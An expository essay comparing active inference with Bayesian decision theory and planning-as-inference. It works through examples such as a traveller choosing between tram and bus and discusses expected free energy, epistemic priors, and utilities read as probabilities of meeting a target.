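# Active inference as a planning method, compared with Bayesian decision theory

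## Two ways to choose an action

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience about how an agent perceives, learns and acts. An active inference agent has a probability model of its world with its preferences built in, so it expects the outcomes it wants. It then infers which actions fit that expected future and usually picks one at random, favouring the better fits. Bayesian decision theory is older and is widely used in economics, statistics and engineering. Its agent represents how probable outcomes are separately from how good they are, and takes the action with the best results on average. Both methods use the same probability theory, and in many problems they lead to the same action.

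A simple choice is enough to distinguish the two methods. A traveller has a train to catch and can get to the station by tram or by bus. The tram arrives on time nine times in ten and the bus six times in ten, and she cares only about arriving on time.

One way to decide is to give catching the train a value of 1 and missing it a value of 0, then choose the option with the higher expected value. The tram's expected value is 0.9 and the bus's is 0.6, so she takes the tram every day.

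The other way is to assume that she has arrived on time and work out which route she probably took. Before taking the goal into account, she considers both routes equally likely, so she can picture 200 trips, 100 by each. Of these, 90 tram trips and 60 bus trips arrive on time, so 60% of the 150 on-time trips were by tram. She then chooses at random, taking the tram with probability 0.6 and the bus with probability 0.4.

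So on two mornings in five she takes the worse route, because she draws her route at random. The inference was correct that the tram was the likelier route, and if she had simply taken the likelier route, she would have matched the first method exactly. Her starting probabilities can also lead her to the worse route. Suppose she takes the bus four days in five out of habit, and puts that habit into her starting probabilities. Now the 200 imagined trips include 40 by tram, of which 36 arrive on time, and 160 by bus, of which 96 do. The tram's share of the on-time trips falls to 27%, so the bus is now the likelier route and taking the likelier route no longer helps her.

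### The terms, one line each

A *utility* is a number u(o) for each outcome o, higher for better outcomes. The *expected utility* of an action a is the average utility of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) u(o), summing over outcomes o.

The bar in p(o | a) marks a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another:

p(x | y) = p(x, y) / p(y).

*Bayes' theorem* turns such a probability around:

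p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y).

For the traveller, p(tram | on time) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.6, which is the same calculation as counting the imagined trips. The prior, p(x), is what she believed before taking y into account, and p(x | y) is the posterior.

A *generative model* is a joint probability distribution over everything in the problem, including things the agent can't see. With hidden states s, observations o and actions a, a simple one is

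p(s, o, a) = p(a) p(s | a) p(o | s).

*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) uses the example of a farmer. Soil quality is the hidden state, crop yield is the observation and fertilising is the action. The farmer can run the model forwards to predict next year's crop, or backwards to infer soil quality from this year's crop. The factor p(a) is the action prior, which is the probability of each action in the model before any goal is considered, as with the habit of taking the bus.

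*Entropy* measures how uncertain a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

An even choice between two routes has an entropy of 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), the 60/40 split has 0.673, and a settled choice has 0. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far one distribution lies from another:

D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)].

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are the same, and it isn't symmetric. The divergence from the tram's outcomes (0.9 on time, 0.1 late) to the bus's (0.6 on time, 0.4 late) is 0.226 nats, and in the other direction it is 0.311 nats. The order therefore matters when an agent tries to make one distribution match the other.

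Last, the *softmax rule* turns scores v(a) into probabilities of acting:

p(a) = exp(γ v(a)) / Σ exp(γ v(b)), summing over all actions b.

The number γ is the precision. If the scores are the two expected utilities, 0.9 and 0.6, the traveller takes the tram 57% of the time at a precision of 1 and 95% of the time at a precision of 10. If the scores are the logarithms of the chances of arriving on time, a precision of 1 gives exactly 60/40. Conditioning on success with an even prior and then sampling an action is the same as making a softmax choice over log probabilities of success with a precision of 1.

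### What the axioms justify

One argument for choosing by expected utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whom Henrion, Breese and Horvitz credit in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* with the best-known formulation of decision theory. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern put four conditions on a person's preferences among gambles with known probabilities. She can compare any two gambles. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it can't be outweighed. If she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when both have the same chance of being replaced by the same third gamble. They proved that anyone who meets these conditions ranks gambles as if by the expected value of some utility function. Her preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit.

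In 1954, Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known. He began with a person's preferences among acts whose results depend on how the world turns out. One of his axioms requires that, in choosing between two acts, she ignore the circumstances in which both have the same result. From his axioms he derived both a probability distribution and a utility function, so a person who obeys the axioms acts as if she had beliefs and values and maximised expected utility.

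This makes an agent's choices consistent. The theorems don't specify what an agent should want, and they don't guarantee that its probabilities are accurate or that anyone mentally computes an average. They also depend on accepting axioms that Gottwald and Braun call rather strong in practice, since these can require that history and context have no effect on a choice between two items. The theorems do imply that an agent obeying the axioms may sample at random from equally good actions but has no reason to randomise otherwise. The expected utility of tossing a coin between two actions is a weighted average of their two expected utilities, so it can't exceed the better one.

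### How planning became a kind of inference

Utility can be treated as a probability because the zero and unit of its scale can be chosen freely. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 1988) applies this to influence diagrams, which are graphs that represent a decision problem with separate nodes for chance events, decisions and value. Researchers already had good algorithms for graphs that contained only chance events. To use these algorithms for decisions, Cooper replaced the value node with a yes-or-no variable whose probability of "yes" increases linearly with value. Most later work uses variables of this kind, which represent success.

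In Cooper's worked example, evidence raises the probability of a hidden condition from 0.4 to 0.62. The first action is worth 4 if the condition holds and −1 if it doesn't, and the second is worth −3 if it holds and 7 if it doesn't. Their expected values are 2.1 and about 0.8. Cooper added 3 to every value and divided by 10, which turned the four values into success probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 1. The first action then succeeds with probability 0.51 and the second with about 0.38, and undoing the rescaling turns 0.51 back into 2.1. His method computes each action's probability of success once and chooses the action with the highest. It involves no sampling, and the prior over actions is irrelevant because the algorithm fixes the action before each computation.

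Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, turned the question round. They set the success variable to "yes", as though the agent had already seen it, and computed the probability of each action given success. They conceded that it may seem surprising to pick the likeliest action given the best possible result, but they proved that this action maximises expected utility. The proof is one application of Bayes' theorem:

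p(action | success) = p(success | action) p(action) / p(success).

The denominator is the same for every action, and Shachter and Peot made p(action) the same too by giving all the alternatives equal priors. The ranking of actions then depends only on p(success | action), which is rescaled expected utility. The traveller's bus habit made her priors unequal, which is why she inferred the wrong route. For a series of decisions, Shachter and Peot worked backwards from the last, fixing each best choice before moving to the one before it.

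Researchers took longer to put planning over many steps into this form. Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated all the actions in a plan as hidden variables with their own priors, and inferred them by assuming that the agent reaches its goal within a set number of steps. This extends the traveller's backward reasoning to a sequence of actions. Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, called the paper very inspiring but noted that it doesn't solve the usual planning problem of finding a rule for acting that maximises expected future reward. Attias's plan is a fixed sequence of actions, so it can't respond to what happens along the way, and someone has to choose the number of steps beforehand.

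Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, removed both restrictions. They imagined a mixture of possible worlds, each of which ends at a different time and gives a reward only at its end. Later endings are less probable, to match the discount on later rewards. The probability of reward in this mixture equals the expected discounted return times a constant, so a policy (the rule that picks an action in each state) that maximises one also maximises the other. Their algorithm alternates between inferring what probably happened, given that the reward came, and revising the policy.

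Toussaint and Storkey described two ways to revise the policy. In the first, the inferred action probabilities become the new policy, and the process repeats. In the tram and bus example, this raises the tram's share from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77%, and on towards certainty. Repeated conditioning therefore reaches the expected-utility choice, although a single round falls well short of it. The second way selects the best action in each state immediately. They used it in their experiments because it converges faster, and observed that with exact inference the procedure is equivalent to policy iteration, a standard planning algorithm. In the simplest problems, then, inference gave the same answer as existing methods. They expected it to be more useful where exact computation is infeasible and approximate inference is needed.

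Psychologists and neuroscientists took up the idea soon afterwards. Solway and Botvinick (2012), in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, proposed that the brain plans by taking reward as a premise and inferring the course of action that best explains it. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, argued that if perception already works by inferring hidden causes from sensory input, planning could use the same machinery. They acknowledged that most of the work so far was theoretical, and that researchers still had to find predictions that would distinguish the approach from rival accounts. Machine learning researchers usually call this family of methods control as inference.

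### Where active inference comes in

Active inference reached similar ground from biology. The neuroscientist Karl Friston first put forward his free energy principle in 2005, as a theory of how the cortex responds to stimuli, and over the following decade he and his colleagues extended it to action. As Gottwald and Braun summarise it, the principle is that organisms keep themselves in a preferred condition, with blood sugar in the right range for instance, by minimising a quantity called variational free energy. For an observation x, hidden causes z and a trial distribution q over those causes, the quantity is

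F(q) = Σ q(z) ln [q(z) / p(x, z)].

Variational free energy, F, reaches its minimum when the agent's approximate belief distribution, q, equals the Bayesian posterior, so an agent that fully minimizes F is doing Bayesian inference. To choose actions, active inference adds a preferred distribution over future outcomes and scores each plan by its expected free energy. This score combines the distance between predicted and preferred outcomes with how much the agent expects to learn.

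Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* that active inference differs from related machine-learning methods mainly in how goals enter the model. Control as inference adds a success variable to a model that otherwise describes the world as it is. Active inference instead biases the model itself towards what the agent wants. This changes the agent's reasons for acting, as Millidge and colleagues find that the active inference objective includes a term for expected information gain that the control as inference objective lacks.

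An active inference agent and an expected-utility agent can choose different actions for any of four reasons, and it's easy to mistake one for another.

Conditioning on success means assuming that the desired outcome has occurred and inferring which action led to it. Shachter and Peot showed that the most probable action is then the one with the highest expected utility, provided that all actions have equal prior probability and the probability of success rises linearly with utility. Many later methods don't use a linear scale. According to Millidge and colleagues, control as inference usually sets the probability of success to the exponential of the reward. With that change, the most probable action is no longer guaranteed to be the best one when outcomes are uncertain.

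Sampling an action is a separate step from scoring the actions, and it isn't specific to either theory. An expected-utility planner can draw its actions from a softmax, and an active inference agent with very high precision almost always takes its best-scored action.

The objective is the quantity used to rank plans. Active inference uses expected free energy, and Bayesian decision theory uses expected utility. Because these quantities differ, two agents with identical beliefs, unlimited computing power and no randomness could still choose different plans.

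Exact inference often takes too much computation, so programs approximate it. A common approximation in active inference treats the hidden states at successive moments as independent. This discards much of the information a planner needs when each state depends on the one before, as the traveller's position at noon depends on her position at 11:55. Gottwald and Braun found that agents using this approximation can fail to head for their goal even in a simple grid world. The approximation causes the failure, so an agent with the same preferences and a better approximation may avoid it.

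## How active inference turns preferences into a sampled action

For problems with a finite number of states, observations and actions, the standard active inference algorithm is a loop. The agent infers the current state of the world, forecasts the outcomes of each plan, scores the forecasts, converts the scores into probabilities and acts. Then it takes in a new observation and starts again.

The traveller's problem can illustrate one pass of the loop if it includes something hidden. Suppose the tram line sometimes has a signal fault. The tram always gets her to the station on time when there is no fault, but only half the time when there is one. She can't see the fault, but the stop has a display board.

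### One pass through the loop

She starts by believing the line has a fault one day in ten. Today the board shows a delay warning. It shows a warning on 90% of days with a fault, but also on 40% of days without one, so the warning is weak evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a fault rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2.

An active inference agent reaches the same 0.2 by minimising variational free energy. To see why, replace p(x, z) in the definition of F with p(z | x) p(x), which is the same quantity. The logarithm then splits into two parts:

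F(q) = D(q(z) ‖ p(z | x)) − ln p(x).

The term −ln p(x) doesn't contain q, so the agent can't lower it by changing its beliefs. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals the posterior, so the lowest possible F is −ln p(x). For the traveller, x is the warning, which has an overall probability of 0.45, so the minimum F is 0.80 nats. If she ignored the board and kept her belief at 0.1, F would be 0.84, and the extra 0.04 is the divergence of that belief from the posterior.

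With only two hidden possibilities, minimizing the free energy F is a roundabout way to do one division. It is more useful in large models, where p(x) is a sum over every combination of hidden causes, because the agent can calculate F for a trial distribution without computing that sum. The agent can also search only among distributions that are easy to handle and use the best of them. Gottwald and Braun note that one could design many other error measures with the same minimum as free energy.

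The agent then forecasts the outcome of each action. With a 20% chance of a fault, the tram arrives on time with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The bus arrives on time with probability 0.6 whether or not the tram line has a fault. For a plan of several actions, the agent runs its model forward one step at a time, and the standard algorithm repeats this for every plan. With four possible actions at each of four steps, there are 256 plans.

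The agent then scores each plan by its expected free energy, G. If the traveller's preferred distribution, p*(o), is 0.95 for arriving on time and 0.05 for arriving late, the tram's G is 0.16 and the bus's is 1.23. The table below shows the parts of each score.

The probability of a plan π is proportional to its prior times an exponential of its score:

q(π) ∝ p(π) exp(−γ G(π)).

This is the softmax rule applied to −G, with the action prior as an extra factor. If there are two plans with equal priors and G values of 1 and 2, then at a precision of 1 the plan with the lower G has e (about 2.7) times the weight of the other, so its probability is 73%. At a precision of 4, it has about 55 times the weight and its probability is 98%. Plans with G values of 11 and 12 would get the same probabilities, because only the difference in G matters.

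The traveller's two scores differ by 1.07, so she takes the tram with 74% probability at a precision of 1 and 99% at a precision of 4. If she has her old habit of taking the bus four days in five, those probabilities fall to 42% and 95%, so she is more likely to take the tram only if the precision is high enough.

The agent can draw a plan at random from these probabilities and carry out its first action. Many implementations don't sample, though. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) takes the next action from the most likely plan. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) adds up the probabilities of all plans that begin with the same action and takes the action with the highest total. *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (Kouw, 2026) does the same. The two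 rules can select different actions. Suppose one plan that begins with a left turn has probability 0.4 and two plans that begin with a right turn have 0.3 each. The most likely plan begins with a left turn, but the most likely first action is a right turn, with a total probability of 0.6.

After acting, the agent observes the result, updates its beliefs and plans again from the new position, discarding the rest of the old plan.

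### Two ways to write the score

Active inference papers write G in two main forms, and Kouw gives both. In one of them, G is the sum of two costs, called risk and ambiguity:

G(π) = D(q(o | π) ‖ p*(o)) + Σ q(s | π) H(p(o | s, π)), summing over states s.

Risk is the divergence of the outcomes the agent predicts from the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would still be about the outcome, on average, if it knew the hidden state.

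In the other form, G is minus the sum of two benefits:

G(π) = −[Σ q(o | π) ln p*(o) + I(π)], summing over outcomes o.

The sum is the expected log preference, which works like an expected utility with ln p*(o) as the utility. I(π) is the information gain, which is how much the agent expects the outcome to change its beliefs about the hidden state. For the traveller, in nats:

| | Tram | Bus |
|---|---|---|
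| Risk | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Ambiguity | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Expected log preference | −0.35 | −1.23 |
| Information gain | 0.19 | 0 |
| G, by either form | 0.16 | 1.23 |

The tram's arrival has an entropy of 0.33 nats. Ambiguity accounts for 0.14 of this, the uncertainty that would remain even if she knew whether there was a fault. The other 0.19 is the information she would expect to gain about the fault by taking the tram. Arriving on time would lower the probability of a fault from 20% to 11%, and arriving late would raise it to 100%. She would learn nothing about the tram line by taking the bus, so all the uncertainty about the bus is ambiguity.

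The two forms agree because risk contains minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, and adding ambiguity to that gives minus the information gain. This holds only if the beliefs in the information gain are the correct posteriors for each possible outcome. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) explicitly assumes that the approximate posterior is close to the true one. It also includes a term for agents that are unsure of their model's parameters, such as how often signals fail, so that learning about these parameters lowers G too.

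The forms also need preferences over outcomes, but some papers define preferences over hidden states instead. Risk then compares predicted states with preferred states, which can change the score a lot. Suppose the traveller's preferred distribution gives a fault a probability of 0.1. On the tram, this implies arriving on time with probability 0.95, as before. The tram's G rises slightly to 0.18, while the bus's falls from 1.23 to 0.72. Neither route affects the signals, so the risk is now the same for both, and the tram has the lower G only because its arrivals are more predictable once the state of the line is known. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (De Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) treats the two versions as distinct cost functions built around the same criteria.

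In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), Champion and colleagues examine how the various definitions are related. They prove, for example, that risk over states plus ambiguity equals another common expression, the negative entropy of the predicted states minus the expected log probability of states and outcomes under the target distribution. The proof assumes that the forecast and the target share the same likelihood, meaning that each hidden state produces outcomes with the same probabilities in both. A modeller who makes this assumption can't choose preferences over states and preferences over outcomes independently. If the tram is on time with probability 1 or 0.5 depending on the state of the line, no preference about that state can produce a preferred distribution in which she is on time less than half the time.

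Even with preferences over outcomes, G depends on how far hidden causes explain the outcomes, as well as on the forecast and the preferences. In the traveller's case, the chances of arriving on time can stay at 0.9 for the tram and 0.6 for the bus while the causes of lateness change. If the tram's delays are pure chance and hidden traffic conditions fully determine the bus's, she takes the tram 55% of the time at a precision of 1. If it's the other way round, she takes the tram 77% of the time. Gottwald and Braun point out this dependence in a similar example with two actions. If utility depended only on when she arrives, each route would have the same expected utility in both cases.

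### Is this conditioning on success?

The traveller in the opening example assumed that she had arrived on time and worked back to the route. Active inference can do the same, depending on how researchers build the goal into the model, which they have done in at least three ways.

One is the success variable. When the agent conditions on success, the probability of a plan is proportional to

p(π) Σ q(o | π) p(success | o), summing over outcomes o.

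This weights each outcome's value by how likely the plan is to produce it. According to Gottwald and Braun, the extra variable is there because conditioning directly on preferred outcomes would ignore whether the agent can realistically achieve them.

Schwöbel, Kiebel and Marković proposed a version of active inference in 2018 that has no success variable. It multiplies the preferred distribution straight into the generative model:

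φ(o, s, π) = p*(o) p(o, s, π).

The result isn't a probability distribution, because its values don't add up to 1. For the traveller, with equal priors on the two routes, they add up to 0.725. Minimising free energy relative to φ automatically rescales them to add up to 1. The average preferred probability of the outcomes is 0.86 for the tram and 0.59 for the other route, so the rescaled probability of the tram is 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.59), or 59%.

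Gottwald and Braun showed that this construction is the same as control as inference. If the probability of success given an outcome equals p*(o), the two formulas are identical, and ln p*(o) serves as the reward. So in this version of active inference, the agent is conditioning on success. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still uses this method. It multiplies preferred future observations into its model, infers the control signals, and classes active inference as a form of control as inference.

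The loop described above instead uses G to set the prior over plans, so the model assumes from the outset that the agent tends to follow plans with low G. That prior contains all the information about the goal, and the agent can infer its action without any future event having to come true. Gottwald and Braun describe this as building optimal behaviour into the model by designing a value function, and call it the most popular formulation of active inference.

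One could still define an artificial success event for each plan, with a probability proportional to exp(−G). Any positive score can be turned into a probability this way, so being able to do this is not specific to active inference. But exp(−G) can't in general match the probability of a success event that depends only on the outcome. Suppose an agent prefers heads and tails equally and can see the result, so ambiguity is zero. A plan that guarantees heads and a plan that guarantees tails each have a G of ln 2, so exp(−G) is 0.5 for both. A plan that tosses a fair coin has a G of 0, so exp(−G) is 1. If success depended only on the outcome, the toss would succeed with the average of the other two probabilities, which is 0.5.

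### A target that moves

When the agent uses G as a prior, any change in its beliefs, q, also changes the target it is fitting them to, because G depends on the outcomes the agent predicts from q. This problem doesn't arise when the agent conditions on success. In ordinary variational inference, the agent fits q to a fixed target, the model's joint probability with the observed values filled in.

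Gottwald and Braun argue that it's then no longer clear what the minimisation achieves. The published algorithms avoid the problem by ignoring the dependence. They first fit beliefs about states separately for each plan, leaving out G. Then they calculate G, treat it as a constant and fit the plan probabilities. Each step is valid variational inference, but the two steps minimise different free energies.

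An algorithm can alternate between two steps and still minimise a single function. Both steps of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard method in statistics, lower the same function relative to the same target. Gottwald and Braun say that the separation in active inference is a design choice that doesn't follow from the formalism. In their grid-world simulations, respecting the dependence could lead to very different behaviour from ignoring it. On their account, one can either regard the algorithm as an approximation to inference under one total free energy or give up the idea that the agent minimises a single function.

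The algorithm is still usable. The traveller can update her beliefs about the signals, score her two routes and choose one without circularity. An expected-utility agent also infers first and decides afterwards. The objection counts against the claim that perception and action are one inference, which is a large part of the theoretical case for active inference.

### Where the information gain comes from

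That claim is harder to defend if G is not simply variational free energy applied to the future, and *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge et al., 2020) argues that it is not. The paper says a natural extension should be a divergence between the agent's beliefs and its generative model, so that minimising it improves the beliefs. It should also bound the log probability of future observations, as variational free energy does for present ones.

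They then constructed a quantity that they say meets both requirements, the free energy of the future. It averages the terms of ordinary free energy over the observations the agent expects. Minimising this quantity penalises expected information gain, whereas minimising G rewards it. The two quantities differ because the free energy of the future uses the beliefs the agent would have after each observation, while G uses those it has before. The average difference between the logarithms of these beliefs is the expected information gain, so subtracting it from the free energy of the future gives G. That subtraction introduces the tendency to seek information, which supporters often present as following from free energy minimisation.

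Kouw reaches a related result. G doesn't have the form of a Kullback-Leibler divergence, because it averages over observations that haven't happened yet. Adding the missing term restores the form, but that term cancels the ambiguity. If the agent also keeps its forecasts equal to those of its model, then the probability of a plan is proportional to its prior times the exponential of its expected log preference. (Kouw describes this as only the risk surviving. His own lemma leaves the expected log preference, which differs from minus the risk by the entropy of the predicted outcomes.)

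For the traveller, this means taking the tram 71% of the time, compared with 74% under G. An expected-utility planner with ln p*(o) as its utility, choosing by softmax at a precision of 1, would also take the tram 71% of the time, so the special objective of active inference adds three percentage points here. The 71% differs from the 59% obtained by multiplying in the preferences because the first method averages the logarithms of the preferred probabilities, while the second averages the probabilities themselves.

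Active inference usually infers whole plans and allows for hidden states, whereas control as inference usually infers one action at a time and assumes the agent can see the state. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), shows that either theory can be rewritten in the other's format, so these differences are conventions of presentation. Information gain in the objective is a harder difference to remove. *Active Inference or Control as Inference* (2020) derives a formulation equivalent to active inference from optimal control with partial observation. Whether such an equivalence covers an agent that seeks information depends on which version of active inference is being compared. For multiplied-in preferences, Gottwald and Braun's result already makes active inference and control as inference the same.

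### Adding priors to recover G

De Vries and colleagues set out to restore the single inference. They leave variational free energy as it is and change the model, multiplying in a preference over future states and three further factors that they call epistemic priors:

- a factor exp(H(q(s | π))) for plans, which favours plans that keep many future states open;
- a factor exp(−H(q(o | s))) for states, which favours states with predictable observations;
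- a factor for pairs of states and observations, which favours those that would teach the agent most about its model's parameters.

They prove that, with these factors in place, free energy equals the average G of the plans plus a complexity term, up to a constant. Complexity is the divergence of the agent's beliefs from the model's own forecast. The best plan probabilities are then

q(π) ∝ p(π) exp(−G(π) − C(π)),

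where C(π) is the complexity of plan π. This is close to the formula in the standard loop, at a precision of 1.

The 2025 paper was conceptual and contained no simulations. In the 2026 paper with the same title, Nuijten and colleagues restated the theorem and made explicit the assumption that, once the sequence of states is given, the agent's beliefs about observations and parameters don't depend on the plan. They also ran a test in a small maze with a clue to where the reward was. The agent with epistemic priors went to the clue in all 200 episodes, and two versions without them never did. This is good evidence that the priors produce the information seeking, but it doesn't show whether an agent should have them in its model. Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors to obtain the decomposition, not to encode prior preferences.

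The epistemic priors also depend on q, since they contain the entropies of the agent's own beliefs, so Gottwald and Braun's moving target remains. Nuijten and colleagues describe the task as a fixed-point problem, in which the agent looks for beliefs that minimise a free energy defined by those same beliefs. They don't prove that a search will always find such a point, but report that a standard gradient method converged in all three of their test environments. In the small maze, though, free energy looked flat after about 500 steps, but the agent needed about 1,500 before it reliably went for the clue. In a larger grid world, free energy even rose during the minimisation in two of the four conditions examined, which they attribute to the epistemic priors reshaping the policy.

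Both papers also treat the constant that normalises the epistemic priors as having no effect on where the minimum lies. For the prior over plans, this constant is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of the entropies of q. It is fixed if the agent adjusts only its plan probabilities, but it changes if the agent also adjusts its forecasts.

The theorem is an identity that holds for any beliefs of the assumed form, and its G is computed from whatever beliefs the agent ends up with, which may differ from what its model predicts. Suppose the state in the traveller's problem is just whether she arrives on time, and she can observe it perfectly. Her model gives the bus a 60% chance of being on time, and her preferred distribution gives it 95%. If she minimises the full free energy, with the epistemic prior changing as her beliefs change, she ends up believing the bus has an 84% chance of being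 on time. If she treats that prior as a constant in each round of fitting, her belief goes to 97%. In both cases her preferences have shifted her prediction, and the size of the shift depends on how the algorithm handles the changing prior.

De Vries and colleagues interpret complexity as the effect of limited computing resources. In this example, though, complexity would remain even with unlimited resources, because the preferences alone move the beliefs away from the forecast. To recover the standard algorithm, one has to fix the beliefs about outcomes to the model's forecast. Complexity is then zero, and the probability of a plan is its prior times exp(−G).

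### G as a constraint on information

Kouw builds that restriction into the problem by requiring the agent's beliefs about states, parameters and observations to match the model's forecasts. He starts from the Bethe free energy, a version of variational free energy that splits into local terms, so a program can minimise it by passing messages between neighbouring parts of the model. With the beliefs constrained, only the plan probabilities are left to fit, and their target stays fixed.

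This leaves the agent with the expected log preference and no reason to seek information. To restore one, Kouw adds a constraint: the information gain the agent expects, averaged over its plans, must be at least as large as the entropy of its preferred distribution. Minimising under a constraint introduces a multiplier, a number that measures how hard the constraint has to push. The resulting plan probabilities are proportional to

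p(π) exp(expected log preference + multiplier × information gain).

When the multiplier is 1, the exponent equals −G. Kouw proves this and checks it numerically in a maze. Over 200 trials, the plan probabilities matched those of a standard expected free energy planner to within rounding error.

The proof has to assume a multiplier of 1, but in Kouw's method the multiplier depends on how much information gain the constraint requires. With no requirement, the traveller takes the tram 71% of the time and expects an average information gain of 0.132 nats, so any requirement below that leaves the multiplier at zero. A requirement of 0.139 nats gives a multiplier of 1 and the earlier figure of 74%. Kouw's rule sets the requirement at the entropy of the traveller's preferred distribution, 0.199 nats. She can't meet it, because even taking the tram every time would yield only 0.186 nats. The multiplier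 therefore rises to the program's cap, and she takes the tram practically every time.

The same thing happened in one of Kouw's experiments, a grid with a clue at the end of a side corridor. No plan could provide the information his rule required, so the multiplier reached its cap of 1,000. G is one member of Kouw's family of objectives, and his derivation gives no general reason to prefer it to the others.

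## One choice between two actions: sampling against taking the best

The simplest comparison is a single choice in which the agent knows each action's chance of success. Because this choice offers no information gain and requires no approximation, any difference between the two methods must come from conditioning on success, the action prior or sampling.

Suppose someone needs an answer from a colleague today. Phoning gets one with probability 0.8 and emailing with probability 0.4. She considers both methods equally likely, then assumes that she got her answer. The probability that she phoned is

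0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 2/3,

and the probability that she emailed is 1/3. If she draws her action from these probabilities, she gets an answer 66.7% of the time (by coincidence, the same number as her probability of phoning). A coin toss between the two methods would get her one 60% of the time, and always phoning 80%. Conditioning on success and then sampling therefore takes her only a third of the way from the coin toss to the best she can do.

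She can get closer by imagining more successes. Suppose she imagines using one method with five colleagues and getting five independent answers. This is 32 times as likely if she phones as if she emails, because 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 and 2⁵ = 32. Her probability of phoning rises to 32/33, or 97%, and sampling now gets her an answer 79% of the time. Each imagined success doubles the odds of phoning, so the number of successes works as a precision. This requires using the same method for all five attempts. If she could choose separately for each colleague, her probability of phoning would still be 2/3 each time. The facts about phoning and emailing don't determine whether she should imagine one success or five.

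The action prior can do more damage than sampling. If she emails nine times in ten and builds that habit into her model, a single imagined success leaves her only an 18% probability of phoning. Her chances of getting an answer are:

| How she chooses | Equal priors | Prior of 9 to 1 for emailing |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from the prior | 60% | 44% |
| Condition on success, then sample | 66.7% | 47.3% |
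| Condition on success, then take the likeliest action | 80% | 40% |
| Take the action with the highest chance of success | 80% | 80% |

With equal priors, sampling alone lowers her chance of success from 80% to 66.7%, a drop of 13.3 percentage points. Her habit lowers it by another 19.4 points. Taking the most probable action doesn't help, as with the traveller's bus habit, so she has to remove the prior first. Dividing each posterior probability by its prior gives 1.82 for phoning and 0.91 for emailing, the same two-to-one ratio as their success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. Bayesian decision theory ranks the actions by those success probabilities from the start, so her habit never enters the calculation.

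Equal priors aren't neutral either, since they depend on how she lists her options. If she counts her work and personal email accounts as separate actions, each with a 0.4 chance of success, and gives all three actions equal priors, her probability of phoning falls from 67% to 50%, even though phoning is still the best action.

### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Getting an answer is a yes-or-no outcome, but the same comparison works for outcomes of many different values. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that one can read a bounded utility function as a probability of success. Take a utility that rises with the size of a money prize, and rescale it to run from 0 for the worst prize to 1 for the best. It now has the mathematical form of a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random amount is no larger than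 x. So one can imagine a random target T for which

u(x) = P(T ≤ x).

If the target is independent of the prize X that the agent receives, then

EU = Σ p(x) u(x) = Σ p(x) P(T ≤ x) = P(X ≥ T).

Maximising expected utility is the same as maximising the probability of meeting the target.

For example, let prizes run from £0 to £100, with utility √(x/100). A certain £64 has a utility of 0.8 and meets the target 80% of the time. A ticket that pays £100 with a 40% chance, and otherwise nothing, meets it 40% of the time. This is again the choice between phoning and emailing. The agent would also prefer a certain £36, which has a utility of 0.6, to an even chance of £100 or nothing. On Castagnoli and Li Calzi's reading, she is cautious because she thinks low targets are more likely than high ones. Half of her targets are £25 or less.

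Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extended the result to Savage's axioms. If an agent obeys these axioms, no one can tell from her choices whether she is maximising expected utility or her chance of meeting an uncertain target. Bordley and LiCalzi also note that the usual way to measure utility already produces a probability. An analyst asks what chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise, would be as good as getting x for sure. If the answer is 80%, the utility of x is 0.8. Some analysts call this a preference probability and keep it apart from real probabilities because no observable event goes with it, but a target supplies such an event, which is that x meets the target.

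It isn't obvious that people have such targets. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the target could be what the agent would get by walking away, a survival threshold she is unsure of, or what someone in her position could fairly expect, but none of these fully convinces them. The equivalence holds anyway, as long as the target is independent of what the agent receives.

Bordley and LiCalzi use inflation to show how independence can fail. Suppose high and low inflation are equally likely. One portfolio returns 6% when inflation is high and 2% when it is low, and another does the reverse. An investor who needs 5% under high inflation and 1% under low always meets her target with the first portfolio, but only half the time with the second. No utility function of the percentage return alone can rank one above the other, because both return 6% or 2% with equal probability. Measuring returns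 and targets after inflation can solve this. If it doesn't, the utility has to depend on the state of the world as well as the return.

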